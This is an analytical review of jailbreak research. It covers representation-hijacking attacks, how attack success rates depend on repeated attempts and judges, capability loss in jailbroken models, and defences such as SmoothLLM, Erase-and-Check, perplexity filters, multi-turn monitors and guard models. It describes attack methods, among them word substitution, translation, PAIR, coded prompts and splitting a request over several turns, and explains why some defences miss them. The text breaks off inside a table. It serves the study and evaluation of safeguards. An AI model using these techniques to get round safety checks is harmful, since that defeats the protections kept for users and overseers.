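*In-Context Representation Hijacking* (Yona, Sarid and colleagues, 2025) describes its attack as bridging the token and prompt levels, though the attack uses no token search. The prompt repeatedly substitutes an ordinary word for a harmful one until the model gives the ordinary word the harmful word's meaning. In a harmless version, a few sentences might describe pedalling a teapot and pumping up its tyres. If the user then asks how to repair a teapot, the model explains how to repair a bicycle.

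The researchers decoded the substitute word's hidden state at each layer of Llama-3-8B. Early layers mostly represented the word's ordinary meaning, and later layers its hidden one. The refusal direction had the most effect at a layer before this change, so the model may check for harm before it represents the hidden meaning. But the averages cover only 29 requests on which the attack worked. Without the same measurements for failed attacks, they can't show that the timing caused the attacks to succeed.

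On Llama-3-70B, the attack scored 75% with a single sentence of context, compared with 28% for direct requests. These percentages are average scores for the quality of the harmful answers, and the researchers had first simplified each request to one harmful idea. The attack scored 31% on GPT-4o and 16% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For PAIR, the researchers cite scores of 62% and 20% on the same two models, taken from other studies.

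More context didn't reliably help. Small Gemma 3 models often missed the substitution and answered about the ordinary word. Larger ones needed fewer examples and tended to refuse when given too many.

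## What does an attack success rate measure?

An attack success rate (ASR) depends on the attack, the requests, the number of attempts allowed, the rule for combining those attempts into one result, the target model's settings, and the judge. Changing one of the other factors can affect the ASR more than changing the attack. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports that translating requests into less common languages had an ASR of 96.0% according to one judge and 2.7% according to another. A high ASR can therefore result from a strong attack, many attempts, or a lenient judge.

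### How repeated attempts raise the rate

Because one successful attempt is usually enough for a request to count, extra attempts raise the ASR even when the attack gets no better. If every attempt has the same probability p of succeeding, independently of the others, then:

P(at least one success in K attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

If each attempt independently has a probability p = 0.01 of succeeding, the probability of at least one success is 1% for one attempt, 22% for AGILE's 25 prompts, about 60% for PAIR's maximum of 90 queries, and 98% for 400 attempts.

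The formula is less reliable for real requests because they differ in difficulty. Suppose half of the requests can never succeed and the other half succeed on 2% of attempts. The average is still 1% per attempt, but the ASR after 90 attempts is 42%, not the 60% given by the formula.

An attack can look better than its rivals because it was given more attempts. The paper that introduced Generation Exploitation, an attack that varies only how the target model samples its words, reported an ASR of 89% on Llama-2-13B, compared with 31% for GCG. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that Generation Exploitation was given 392 responses per request and GCG was given one. They liken this to comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another.

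The effect of the target's settings on the success rate depends on the number of attempts. A model usually picks each token partly at random, and its temperature setting controls how random the choice is. Chouldechova and colleagues varied the temperature of Llama 2 and found that, at all but the highest temperatures, about 20% of single responses succeeded. But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 responses rose with temperature. Higher temperatures made success less likely on many requests, but gave others a small chance of success instead of almost none, and a small chance per attempt can become a large one over 49 attempts.

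A fair test of an attack that gets 50 attempts would therefore also send the plain request 50 times. Chouldechova and colleagues did this with Llama-2-7B and Chu and colleagues' 160 questions. Sent this way at a high temperature, the plain questions succeeded 83% of the time. Chu and colleagues had reported 31% for one plain attempt and 88% for their best attack. Most of their other attacks succeeded less than 60% of the time. The two teams used different judges, so the 83% and 88% are only roughly comparable.

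Some of those questions hardly needed a jailbreak, such as one about how subscriptions to adult websites work. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that an answer would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten questions about political activities. A model that answers the others isn't necessarily unsafe, so a high ASR on this set partly reflects the choice of questions.

Nguyen and colleagues tested 50 AdvBench requests, which are more plainly harmful. They sent each one unchanged to Llama-2-7B 100 times, at the default temperature of Ollama, a program for running open models. None of their three judges found a success with one attempt per request. With 100 attempts, the strictest judge found at least one success for 50% of the requests, and an informal check by hand put the figure at about 42%. If all the requests were equally difficult, a success rate of 0.7% per attempt would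 produce the 50% figure. The researchers suggest that safety training may make harmful answers unlikely but not impossible.

### How repeated attempts multiply a judge's mistakes

The same formula applies to a judge's false positives. If a judge wrongly accepts 1% of failed responses, and its errors are independent, it has a 39.5% chance of accepting at least one in 50 failed attempts. An attack that never worked would then have an ASR of nearly 40%.

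Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) give a real example in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. Best-of-N, an attack that randomly changes a request's characters, had up to 10,000 attempts at each request and achieved the highest ASR in one comparison of attacks. When the researchers multiplied each attack's ASR by the judge's precision, the share of responses it counted as harmful that people also considered harmful, Best-of-N fell from first place to last.

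This correction is rough because precision describes a single response, but a request may have several accepted responses, and the attack succeeds if at least one of them is a real success. Schwinn and colleagues therefore recommend collecting several accepted responses for each request instead of stopping at the first.

### What counts as a successful answer

The simplest judge searches the reply for refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry". If someone asked how to fold a paper aeroplane and the model replied that paper is a wonderful material, this judge would count the reply as a success because it contains no refusal phrase, even though it doesn't answer the question.

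The method of judging responses can greatly change the attack success rate, even for an ordinary GCG attack. When Tan and colleagues checked for refusal phrases instead of using GPT-4o as the judge, GCG's success rate was 31 percentage points higher on Qwen2.5-0.5B and 29 points higher on Llama-3.2-1B.

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, designed a judge that also considers whether the answer would help. A language model decides whether the response is a refusal, then rates how specific and how convincing it is from 1 to 5. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is:

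score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) ÷ 2

A refusal is marked 1 for "refused", so it always scores 0. If a response is rated 4 for being specific and 2 for being convincing, the ratings become 0.75 and 0.25 after rescaling, and the response scores 0.5.

Their concern began with a report that translating requests into Scots Gaelic jailbroke GPT-4 43% of the time. When they tried to reproduce this result, GPT-4 didn't refuse, but its full replies were mostly empty or incoherent and gave no usable instructions.

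To test the judges, five people rated 1,361 responses, and their ratings were converted to a scale from 0 to 1. Judging by refusal phrases gave scores that were on average 0.484 above the human ratings, while StrongREJECT's were only 0.012 above them. For attacks on GPT-3.5, the ranking by refusal phrases was closer to the reverse of the human ranking, with a rank correlation of −0.39, compared with 0.85 for StrongREJECT.

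StrongREJECT's standard works well for requests for instructions, where a vague answer is of little use. It works less well for harassment, because an abusive message can hurt someone without being specific or convincing.

### Eight attacks, three judges

In October 2026, Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks on Llama-2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B, using the same 50 AdvBench requests. They compared three ways of judging whether an attack had succeeded: a search for refusal phrases, a classifier trained on people's preferences between responses, and the language model Qwen3-30B following StrongREJECT's instructions. Under the third method, a response counted as a success if it scored above 0.5. The table gives average success rates across the three models.

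| Attack | Refusal phrases | Trained classifier | StrongREJECT criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Rewriting | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| GCG | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| DeepInception | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| AutoDAN | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
| PAP | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Harmful examples placed before the request | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |
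| Request alone | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

Translation had the highest success rate under the first two judges and the lowest under the third. The researchers read the 50 Vicuna responses that went to the classifier and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. The classifier counted 40 of the 50 as successes, so at least 21 of those must have been translations rather than answers.

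The choice of judge can also change which model looks weakest. In the rewriting attack, the target model itself rewords the request. Judged by refusal phrases, this attack succeeded on 66% of requests to Llama 2, 98% to Vicuna and 100% to Qwen3. Judged by StrongREJECT's criteria, it succeeded on 0% for Llama 2, 64% for Vicuna and 4% for Qwen3. Changing the judge therefore moved Qwen3 from the most vulnerable of the three to almost as resistant as Llama 2.

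Neither judge was consistently stricter than the other. The classifier accepted far more translations than the StrongREJECT judge did, but it accepted none of the responses to DeepInception's fictional prompts. The study had no independent human labels, so its results don't show how often each judge was wrong.

Nguyen and colleagues also changed how many attempts two attacks had on Vicuna. At first, DeepInception had one response per request, while rewriting had five separate searches of up to five rounds each. By StrongREJECT's criteria, DeepInception succeeded on 32% of requests and rewriting on 64%. They then gave DeepInception five responses per request and cut rewriting to a single search of up to five rounds. DeepInception's success rate rose to 66%, and rewriting's fell to 16%.

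The reversal doesn't prove that DeepInception is better, or that the number of responses explains the whole change, because rewriting also lost four of its five starting points and so had fewer kinds of wording to explore. The repeated-attempt formula overestimates DeepInception's result. If each attempt had an independent 32% chance of success, five attempts would have succeeded on 85% of requests. They succeeded on 66%, presumably because some requests were much harder than others.

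The study is small, so each request accounts for two percentage points. The models are also small, two of them are from 2023, and the researchers didn't repeat the full experiment to measure how much the results vary by chance. Qwen3-30B judged the results after writing PAP's prompts and guiding PAIR's searches, which may have favoured those attacks. But these problems can't easily explain changes as large as translation's fall from 144 to 4 successes out of 150, or a ranking that moved by 82 points.

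### How accurate the judges are

Recent estimates of judges' accuracy range from excellent to little better than chance, depending partly on which responses the researchers include. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges with human labels on sets of 400 and 330 responses. A newer Qwen model following StrongREJECT's instructions matched the human labels on 89.5% and 93.0% of responses. Only JADES, which breaks a request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each, did better, at 92.3% and 95.2%.

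A judge's accuracy can look high because most attacks fail. In Mu's second set, only 73 of the 330 responses were successes, so a judge that labeled every response a failure would be 78% accurate. The JailbreakBench judge, which gives a single yes-or-no verdict, was 85.5% accurate on this set, but people disagreed with about 35% of the successes it reported.

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) found larger errors on 596 responses from HarmBench, about 45% of which people had labelled harmful. HarmBench's classifier caught 97% of the harmful responses, but 16.5% of the responses it flagged were harmless. Three small chat models caught between 6% and 65% of the harmful responses. Gao's figures imply an ASR of 53% if the classifier judges the responses and as little as 3% if one of the chat models does. Gao didn't tune the chat models' instructions, so better wording might have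 improved their results.

Schwinn and colleagues reached the most pessimistic result. On a sample balanced between harmful and harmless responses, four judges performed only slightly better than chance on average. However, the researchers had asked people to label only responses that a version of StrongREJECT's judge had already classified as harmful, so that judge had misclassified every harmless response in the sample. The result is good evidence that judges make some of the same mistakes, but it probably understates their accuracy on a typical set of responses.

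Even two equally accurate judges, or one judge used on two models, can produce different ASRs. Chouldechova and colleagues show this for single attempts with the formula:

expected ASR = (T × α) + [F × (1 − α)]

Here α is the true success rate, T is the share of real successes that the judge accepts, and F is the share of failures that it accepts. Suppose α is 50% on two models and the judge is 80% accurate on both. If T is 0.9 and F is 0.3 on the first model, its expected ASR is 60%. If T is 0.76 and F is 0.16 on the second, its expected ASR is 46%. The first model looks less safe, although the two are equally vulnerable.

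Chouldechova and colleagues also cite a real case in which changing the judge reversed which model had the higher ASR. In tests of one attack, the ASR was 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% with a ChatGPT judge. Researchers can detect such problems by checking the judge separately on each model and attack, but few do.

### How good a jailbroken answer is

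A judge can tell whether an answer looks useful more easily than whether it is correct. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided having to assess dangerous instructions by making models refuse school mathematics and multiple-choice biology questions. They could then jailbreak the models and mark the answers. Their measure of lost quality counts only questions that the model answered:

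jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) ÷ normal accuracy

PAIR caused one of the largest losses. It reduced Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy on school mathematics from 94% to roughly 8%, a relative drop of about 91%. An added instruction to answer mathematics questions caused no loss, so the model had kept its ability. The drop may be partly due to the fact that PAIR could reword the questions, since a small change to a mathematics problem can change its answer. The size of the loss was not clearly related to how often an attack got past the refusal.

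The researchers also used a safeguard already in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They rewrote mathematics problems to involve bombs or drugs, and made control versions about things like unicorns to check that odd subjects didn't confuse the model. PAIR and TAP got answers to more than 99% of the harmful-sounding problems, but jailbreaks lowered accuracy by up to 26%.

Newer and more capable models seem to lose less accuracy when jailbroken. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's models with five sets of biology questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its normal accuracy on average, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when allowed the most reasoning. Most of the jailbreaks used codes, which the stronger models were better at reading.

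Nikolić and colleagues had found no such benefit from size when they compared Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. The two studies used different models and attacks, so they don't necessarily conflict. Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of asking for each answer, as a determined attacker might, and reported the best result, which makes the losses smaller.

Across the models Zhu and colleagues tested, performance fell more on questions that needed more reasoning. The average loss was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and 12.0% on a set that mainly tests recall. In a preliminary test on a longer agentic task, a version of Opus 4.6 without safety training lost 40%. Multiple-choice biology questions may therefore understate the loss on complicated projects. Still, the researchers, who work at Anthropic, advise developers not to count on jailbreaks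 making a strong model much less capable.

### Variation within one attack

An attack is often a family of methods with adjustable settings, and researchers tend to report the best ones. In May 2026, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal argued in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* that they should report the whole range. They propose two measures:

variant sensitivity = (best ASR − mean ASR) ÷ best ASR

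union coverage = requests on which any variant succeeds ÷ requests tested

A variant sensitivity near 0 means the best result is typical, and one near 1 means it is exceptional. Union coverage estimates what an attacker could achieve by trying every variant.

Maple and colleagues tested nine variants of PAIR on Mistral-7B, combining its three sets of attacker instructions with one, two or three rounds of revision. The best variant succeeded on 69% of 100 HarmBench requests and the average variant on 39.7%, for a sensitivity of 0.425 (the gap between the two rates divided by the best rate). For 88% of the requests, at least one of the nine variants succeeded.

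The range was much wider for bijection learning, which teaches the target model a code and then asks the question in that code. On Mistral-7B, the best of 36 variants succeeded on 81% of requests, but the average across variants was only 15.9%. For every request, at least one variant succeeded. On Llama-3.1-8B, the best variant succeeded on 17% of requests, and all the variants combined succeeded on 43%.

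Both measures depend on which variants the researchers include. Fifteen of the 36 bijection variants never worked on Mistral-7B, and leaving them out would have raised the average considerably. Union coverage also rises with the number of attempts. Maple and colleagues say that PAIR's three sets of instructions complement each other because they succeed on different requests. With three rounds of revision, the sets succeeded on 53%, 55% and 69% of requests, and together they covered 88%. Three unrelated attempts with the same success rates would cover more, about 93%. Running the best set three times would have shown whether varying the instructions helps more than trying again.

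Maple and colleagues accept that the best ASR is a valid measure of an attack's strongest setting, but they object to reporting it alone, especially when one attack's best setting is compared with another's default. Although the evidence comes from two attacks on small open models, reporting results for variants that researchers have already run would take little extra work.

### When one success is enough

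An attacker may need only one answer, and a single detailed and harmful answer is enough to prove that a safeguard can fail. For that purpose, it doesn't matter whether the attack works 30% or 60% of the time, and a person can check the answer by hand, without an automated judge. Chouldechova and colleagues explicitly exclude this use of red teaming from their criticism.

One success can't show that an attack is better than another, that one model is safer than another, or that models are improving, because those claims are about how often attacks succeed. Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing ASRs. The rates must represent quantities that are meaningful to compare, so a rate for one attempt shouldn't be compared with a rate for 392 attempts. The tests must also measure those quantities accurately, using requests that are really harmful and a judge whose errors don't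 favour either side of the comparison.

The two recent figures for ReNeLLM on GPT-4o fail this test. They are more than 60 points apart, even though they come from the same requests. Both studies show that the attack can work. But if one figure had come from an older model and the other from a newer one, readers could easily have mistaken the difference for progress in safety.

Researchers can match conditions without all choosing the same number of attempts. Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting how success rises as attempts increase. Readers can then use the part of the curve that fits their situation, since an attacker can make far more attempts on an open model than on one whose provider monitors accounts. Nguyen and colleagues also recommend sending the plain request equally often for comparison. The industry group MLCommons uses a paired measure too, comparing a system's safety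 with and without an attack.

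## Why do filters built for suffixes miss fluent prompts?

Token-level attacks usually leave an odd string in one part of the prompt. Several defences try to remove this string, scramble it or detect its high perplexity before the model answers. A fluent prompt contains no such string, so any guarantee that assumes one doesn't apply. These defences still stop some fluent prompts, but when Pratap and colleagues tested six of them in *Breaking the Assumptions*, none gave consistent protection. The results are too noisy to show which defences helped and which did harm.

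Pratap and colleagues studied open models that people run on their own machines, without a commercial provider's moderation. They used six models with 14 to 35 billion parameters and 100 fluent prompts, mostly from public sources such as Reddit and Discord. They identified the assumption each defence needed and predicted how the results should look if fluent prompts broke that assumption. They made these predictions before examining the 13,800 records.

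### SmoothLLM

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) exploits the fragility of GCG suffixes. It makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes a share of the characters in each, and sends them all to the model. A judge decides whether each reply is a jailbreak, and the user gets one of the replies that match the majority verdict.

The guarantee assumes that the attack fails whenever at least k characters of its suffix change. From k and the lengths of the prompt and suffix, Robey and colleagues calculate α, the probability that one altered copy does not produce a jailbreak. With N copies:

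P(defence succeeds) = Σ C(N, t) × αᵗ × (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed over every t from N/2 to N

Here C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. Voting makes the more likely outcome even more likely. With ten copies, the vote stops the attack more than 99% of the time if α is 0.8, but only 15% of the time if α is 0.3, which is half as often as a single altered copy would.

A story about a museum leaflet is still readable when one character in ten is wrong. No small value of k describes it, so we can't use the formula to predict α. The model may still refuse the altered copies, but the guarantee gives no reason to expect this.

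Later versions relax the assumption. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) lets a small fraction of heavily altered copies succeed, but its guarantee still concerns a suffix. Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, remove the suffix from the mathematics altogether. To keep the chance of failure below ε, they require:

α ≥ ½ + √[ln(1/ε) ÷ 2N]

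With ten copies and a 5% chance of failure, the bound requires α to be at least 0.89. Lin and colleagues call this bound tight, but the exact formula above requires only about 0.70. Their result covers fluent prompts only if the defender already knows that the model will refuse most altered copies, which is what the defender needs to find out.

### Erase-and-Check

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) introduces Erase-and-Check, which removes tokens from the end of a prompt one at a time, up to a limit d. The method runs a safety filter on the full prompt and every shortened version, and rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of them.

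Suppose a filter recognises the request "fold a paper plane", d is 3, and each word or symbol is one token.

| Tokens erased | Request with a suffix | Request inside a scenario |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | fold a paper plane tulip ]] 7 | Grandpa creased the sheet until it could glide |
| 1 | fold a paper plane tulip ]] | Grandpa creased the sheet until it could |
| 2 | fold a paper plane tulip | Grandpa creased the sheet until it |
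| 3 | fold a paper plane | Grandpa creased the sheet until |

With the suffix, the third erasure restores the original request, which the filter flags. The same would happen with any other suffix of up to three tokens, however the attacker found it. For suffixes of at most d tokens, therefore:

P(Erase-and-Check flags request + suffix) ≥ P(filter flags request alone)

With the scenario, the whole sentence carries the meaning, so no erasure leaves the request that the filter recognizes. A good filter might still detect the purpose of the Grandpa scenario and flag the sentence, but the guarantee doesn't ensure this. The guarantee also fails for a suffix of four tokens, though the defender can fix that by raising d.

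Kumar and colleagues could measure the guaranteed detection rate without running an attack, because it depends only on how well the filter recognises plain requests. A filter based on Llama 2 flagged 92% of AdvBench requests. A small classifier flagged all 120 of its test requests, but these came from the same dataset as the 400 harmful requests used to train it.

Other versions of Erase-and-Check cover tokens inserted elsewhere in the prompt, but they take much longer to run. When the attacker could scatter up to six tokens anywhere, the small classifier needed 28 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.01 seconds to check the prompt once.

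### Defences that rewrite the prompt

Self-Denoised Smoothing hides some of the words at random, has the model fill the gaps, and takes a vote over several reconstructions. The defense relies on this process removing the attack while preserving the meaning of ordinary prompts. A gibberish suffix is hard to reconstruct, but a story usually isn't, because the remaining words suggest the missing ones. Pratap and colleagues therefore expected the model to rebuild an attack written as a story.

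In *Advancing the Robustness of Large Language Models through Self-Denoised Smoothing*, Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024) prove that replacing a limited number of words won't change the method's answer in classification tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive. This guarantee doesn't cover jailbreaks, but they also tested those on Vicuna-13B. When PAIR attacked the defended model directly, hiding 30% of the words raised the refusal rate from 28% to 68%.

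Semantic Smoothing also takes a vote, but over complete rewrites of the prompt. A small trained network chooses which of seven operations the model applies, such as correcting the spelling, translating the prompt or summarising it. The defence assumes that a rewrite can break an attack without changing what an ordinary user wants. Pratap and colleagues object that a fluent attack works through its meaning, so any faithful rewrite will preserve the attack.

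That objection goes too far, because a scenario's meaning includes the invented context as well as the request. A summary can drop some of that context and make the request easier to recognise. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2024) gives this as the reason summarising works against PAIR.

They compared their method with SmoothLLM and Erase-and-Check on Vicuna-13B, using 50 AdvBench requests. The GCG prompts came from attacks on the undefended model, while PAIR and AutoDAN attacked the defended model directly. The last column gives the share of requirements the model met in a test of ordinary instruction following.

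| Defence | GCG success | PAIR success | AutoDAN success | Requirements met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 76% | 90% | 46.8% |
| SmoothLLM (character swaps) | 0% | 48% | 56% | 18.7% |
| Erase-and-Check | 0% | 28% | 60% | 22.9% |
| Semantic Smoothing | 2% | 34% | 42% | 44.2% |

All three defences nearly eliminated successful GCG attacks but reduced the success of fluent attacks much less. Erase-and-Check was the most effective of the three against PAIR, even though its guarantee doesn't cover that attack. Its filter can detect some disguised requests, and checking many shortened versions of a prompt gives it more chances to catch them.

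Those extra chances also lead Erase-and-Check to reject more harmless prompts. On the instruction test, Vicuna met less than half as many requirements with Erase-and-Check as without a defence. Kumar and colleagues had found that a version with the Llama 2 filter accepted 97% of safe prompts. But their safe prompts were simple questions written by ChatGPT, such as how solar energy works, while the instruction test includes odd demands such as answering entirely in lower case.

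### Perplexity filtering

A perplexity filter can separate attacks from harmless prompts only if the attacks look less like ordinary text, and fluent attacks don't. Pratap and colleagues acknowledge that the filter's designers had already warned that it misses human-written jailbreaks. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports the same pattern for prompt injection, where a perplexity threshold worked extremely well against an attack that produced unreadable strings but poorly against one that wrote readable text. A perplexity filter also had almost no effect on AGILE.

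### Results on single prompts

Pratap and colleagues sent each of their 100 prompts to every model, with and without the defences. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Model | No defence | SmoothLLM | Erase-and-Check | Self-Denoised Smoothing | Semantic Smoothing | Perplexity filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0% | 0% | 4% | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0% | 4% | 11% | 0% | 1.5% | 1.2% |
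| Phi-4 14B | 24% | 38% | 20% | 36% | 32% | 11% |
| Granite 4.1 30B | 56% | 49% | 43% | 28% | 62.5% | 52% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mean | 13.33% | 15.17% | 13.16% | 10.66% | 16.00% | 11.53% |

Four models refused every prompt without any defence, so the defences could show a benefit only on Phi-4 and Granite. Pratap and colleagues conclude that, for single prompts, choosing a model that refuses well matters more than adding a defence to one that doesn't. The table supports this, since no defence brought the attack success rate on Phi-4 or Granite near zero.

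The four models may have resisted some of the prompts because they had seen them in training, since the prompts came largely from public collections that developers can train on. If so, the models might be less resistant to unfamiliar prompts, as GPT-3.5 was to reworded jailbreaks.

The prompts were not tailored to the defences either. An attacker who knew which defence was in use could adapt to it, so the defences' failures here are stronger evidence of weakness. Any apparent benefit from a defence might also disappear against such an attacker.

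### Noise in the comparison

In 11 of the 30 cases with a defence, attacks succeeded more often than without one. Pratap and colleagues conclude that defences sometimes make models less safe, and they attribute the increases on the four resistant models entirely to the defences. This is hard to accept because the perplexity filter's detector was never triggered in 3,000 records, yet attack success fell from 24% to 11% on Phi-4 and rose from 0% to 5% on Gemma.

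A second rule, based on a ratio of tokens, filtered 803 of those records and might explain the fall on Phi-4. It can't explain the rise on Gemma, because blocking prompts can't make a model answer more of them. The most likely explanation is that randomness in the models' replies changed the results when the researchers reran the prompts.

Erase-and-Check, as Kumar and colleagues designed it, also only blocks prompts, but in the table attacks succeeded more often with it on three models. The two blocking defences account for five of the 11 increases. On Phi-4 and Granite, the average success rate fell from 40% without a defence to 31.5% with either Erase-and-Check or the perplexity filter, so the fall is weak evidence that erasing tokens helped.

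Pratap and colleagues emphasise another result, that the attack's success rate against Erase-and-Check was 13.16% whether the filter could erase 10%, 30% or 50% of each prompt. They take this as proof that the attack has no removable part. But fresh replies would probably have varied a little, so the identical figure suggests that the three tests reused the same replies. They also count 91 successful jailbreaks among records in which every shortened version of the prompt was unsafe. If "unsafe" is the filter's verdict, Erase-and-Check should have blocked all 91.

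The most striking increase was on Phi-4, where SmoothLLM raised the attack success rate from 24% to 38%. Pratap and colleagues suggest this is because misspelt text looks less like the requests the model learned to refuse. In their test, a difference this large would occur by chance about 3% of the time. However, they made 30 comparisons without correcting for multiple testing, so one such result could easily be a fluke.

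Jailbreaks succeeded more often against Phi-4 with all three defences that alter the prompt and less often with both that leave it unchanged, which is some further evidence that the increase is real. But the three defences also take votes, which can turn a likely jailbreak into a nearly certain one, so misspellings may not be the cause. The increase could also come from judging errors. When Robey and colleagues changed many characters, the model often replied that the question made no sense, and some judges counted this as a jailbreak. Llama Guard 3, the judge in the 2026 tests, checks for unsafe content and is less likely to make that mistake.

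Self-Denoised Smoothing seems to have helped against fluent prompts on Granite, where it halved the attack success rate from 56% to 28%. This is the strongest statistical result in the table, and the difference is too large to dismiss as chance even after correcting for 30 comparisons. The drop is also twice the size of the increase on Phi-4, which Pratap and colleagues call the largest single-prompt effect in their study. But the defence didn't protect reliably, since attack success rose on Phi-4, and the success rates exclude the 7.2% of its runs across all models that ended in errors.

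Errors by the judge add further uncertainty. Three people checked a subset of its labels, but Pratap and colleagues don't report how often these people disagreed with the judge. Without several runs of the undefended test, we also don't know how much the results vary by chance, so a difference of two or three points between the averages means little.

### Requests split over several turns

The sixth defence checks the whole conversation, because an attacker can split a request into questions that look harmless separately. For example, someone who wanted to fold a paper aeroplane might ask which paper is stiffest, how to make a sharp crease and what shape a wing should be, then ask the model to put the steps in order. A filter that checks one message at a time may not flag any of these.

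The published monitor reads the conversation so far and decides after each turn whether to stop it. Pratap and colleagues added a standard statistical rule called CUSUM to make that decision. Each turn i gets a score ℓᵢ, which is positive if the turn looks more like part of an attack than part of an ordinary conversation and negative otherwise. The rule keeps a running total that can't fall below zero:

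Gᵢ = max(0, Gᵢ₋₁ + ℓᵢ)

The monitor raises an alarm when G reaches a threshold. If the threshold is 2 and every turn scores 0.8, the alarm comes on the third turn. If the four questions about paper score −0.3, 0.2, −0.4 and 0.9, G goes from 0 to 0.2, to 0, to 0.9, so there is no alarm. CUSUM detects an attack about as quickly as any rule can for a given rate of false alarms, but only if the attack's turns have positive scores on average, and they can fail to when a request is split into innocent questions.

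Pratap and colleagues ran 1,000 four-turn conversations with each of six models. The attacks succeeded in 42.10% of conversations overall, ranging from 5.0% on OLMo to 75.7% on DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen had both refused all 100 single prompts, yet the four-turn attacks succeeded on Qwen 34.9% of the time. Refusal of well-known single prompts is therefore a poor predictor of how a model will handle a request spread over several turns.

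The monitor flagged only 306 of the 2,526 successful attacks, or 12.11%. Even if each of those flags had prevented the harmful reply, the success rate would have fallen only to 37.0%. The monitor also flagged 15.1% of the unsuccessful attacks, so a flag was not a useful sign that an attack was working.

Pratap and colleagues call the monitor's alarms on unsuccessful attacks false positives, though those conversations were still attempts to get harmful content, so flagging them isn't necessarily wrong. The study describes no ordinary conversations, so we can't tell from it how often the monitor would interrupt an innocent user.

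This is also not a direct test of the published monitor, whose designers reported a 93% success rate on their own set of split requests. The CUSUM rule was not part of that monitor, and half of the conversations used a scorer that only looked for keywords, which detects politely worded questions poorly. Pratap and colleagues don't report separate results for the two scorers. They suggest their attacks were also less suspicious than those in the original tests.

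There was no multi-turn test without the monitor, so the 42.10% doesn't measure how much harm the monitor did or prevented. That figure also comes from a different set of conversations than the 13.33% for single prompts. Even so, chance can't explain DeepSeek-R1's rise from 0% to 75.7%.

*MultiBreak* (2026) compares the two kinds of attack more directly, using the same harmful aims and allowing one attempt each. Conversations succeeded more often than single prompts produced by an automated attack, but the comparison sorts conversations by how many turns a successful jailbreak had needed, so it may favour those already known to work.

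### What a guarantee against suffixes is worth

Erase-and-Check's guarantee is still useful because it covers every suffix up to the chosen length, including those from search methods not yet invented. A perplexity filter has no such guarantee, and attackers have learned to produce suffixes that pass it. SmoothLLM's guarantee is weaker in practice because it depends on how fragile a particular suffix is, which the defender doesn't know when a prompt arrives.

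The guarantee matters most to an organisation that runs an open model for other people. An attacker can download the same model and use its gradients to find a suffix, but can't remove the organisation's filter. The guarantee matters less to the provider of a leading closed model, since suffixes made on small open models rarely transfer to leading closed ones. It offers no protection when attackers run the model themselves, because they can turn the filter off.

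Even where the guarantee applies, Erase-and-Check blocks a disguised request only if its filter detects the harmful meaning. If an attacker adds a suffix to such a request, as EnJa does, Erase-and-Check can remove a short enough suffix, but the filter must still classify the disguised request that remains.

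## What do guard models, internal monitors and better-trained refusals stop?

These safeguards respond to harmful meaning instead of odd-looking text, so they stop many reworded requests that pass a perplexity filter. Guard models classify prompts and answers, internal monitors check the model's hidden states, and better refusal training changes the model itself. Each misses some attacks, so the best-protected commercial systems use several together. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has still broken every system it has tested, but this now takes experts hours instead of minutes for some subjects on some systems.

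### Guard models

A guard model is a language model trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. An input guard checks the prompt before the main model answers, and an output guard checks the answer, usually together with the prompt. Llama Guard, which PAIR uses as its judge, can be used as either.

Rewording should work better against input guards than against output guards. If a user asks for a scene in which Grandpa makes a sheet of paper glide, an input guard has to infer that the user wants to fold a paper aeroplane. An output guard can check the folding instructions themselves. The attacker can't leave out the instructions without making the answer useless, although the prompt may get the model to disguise them.

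*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) compared 19 attacks and 15 defences using the 100 JailbreakBench requests. The table shows how often three of the attacks succeeded on GPT-3.5. DSN, which adds an optimised suffix, had 15 queries per request. SequentialBreak, which disguises the request with fixed templates, had 36, and ReNeLLM had 80.

| Defence | Text it reads | DSN | SequentialBreak | ReNeLLM |
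|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 94% | 100% | 95% |
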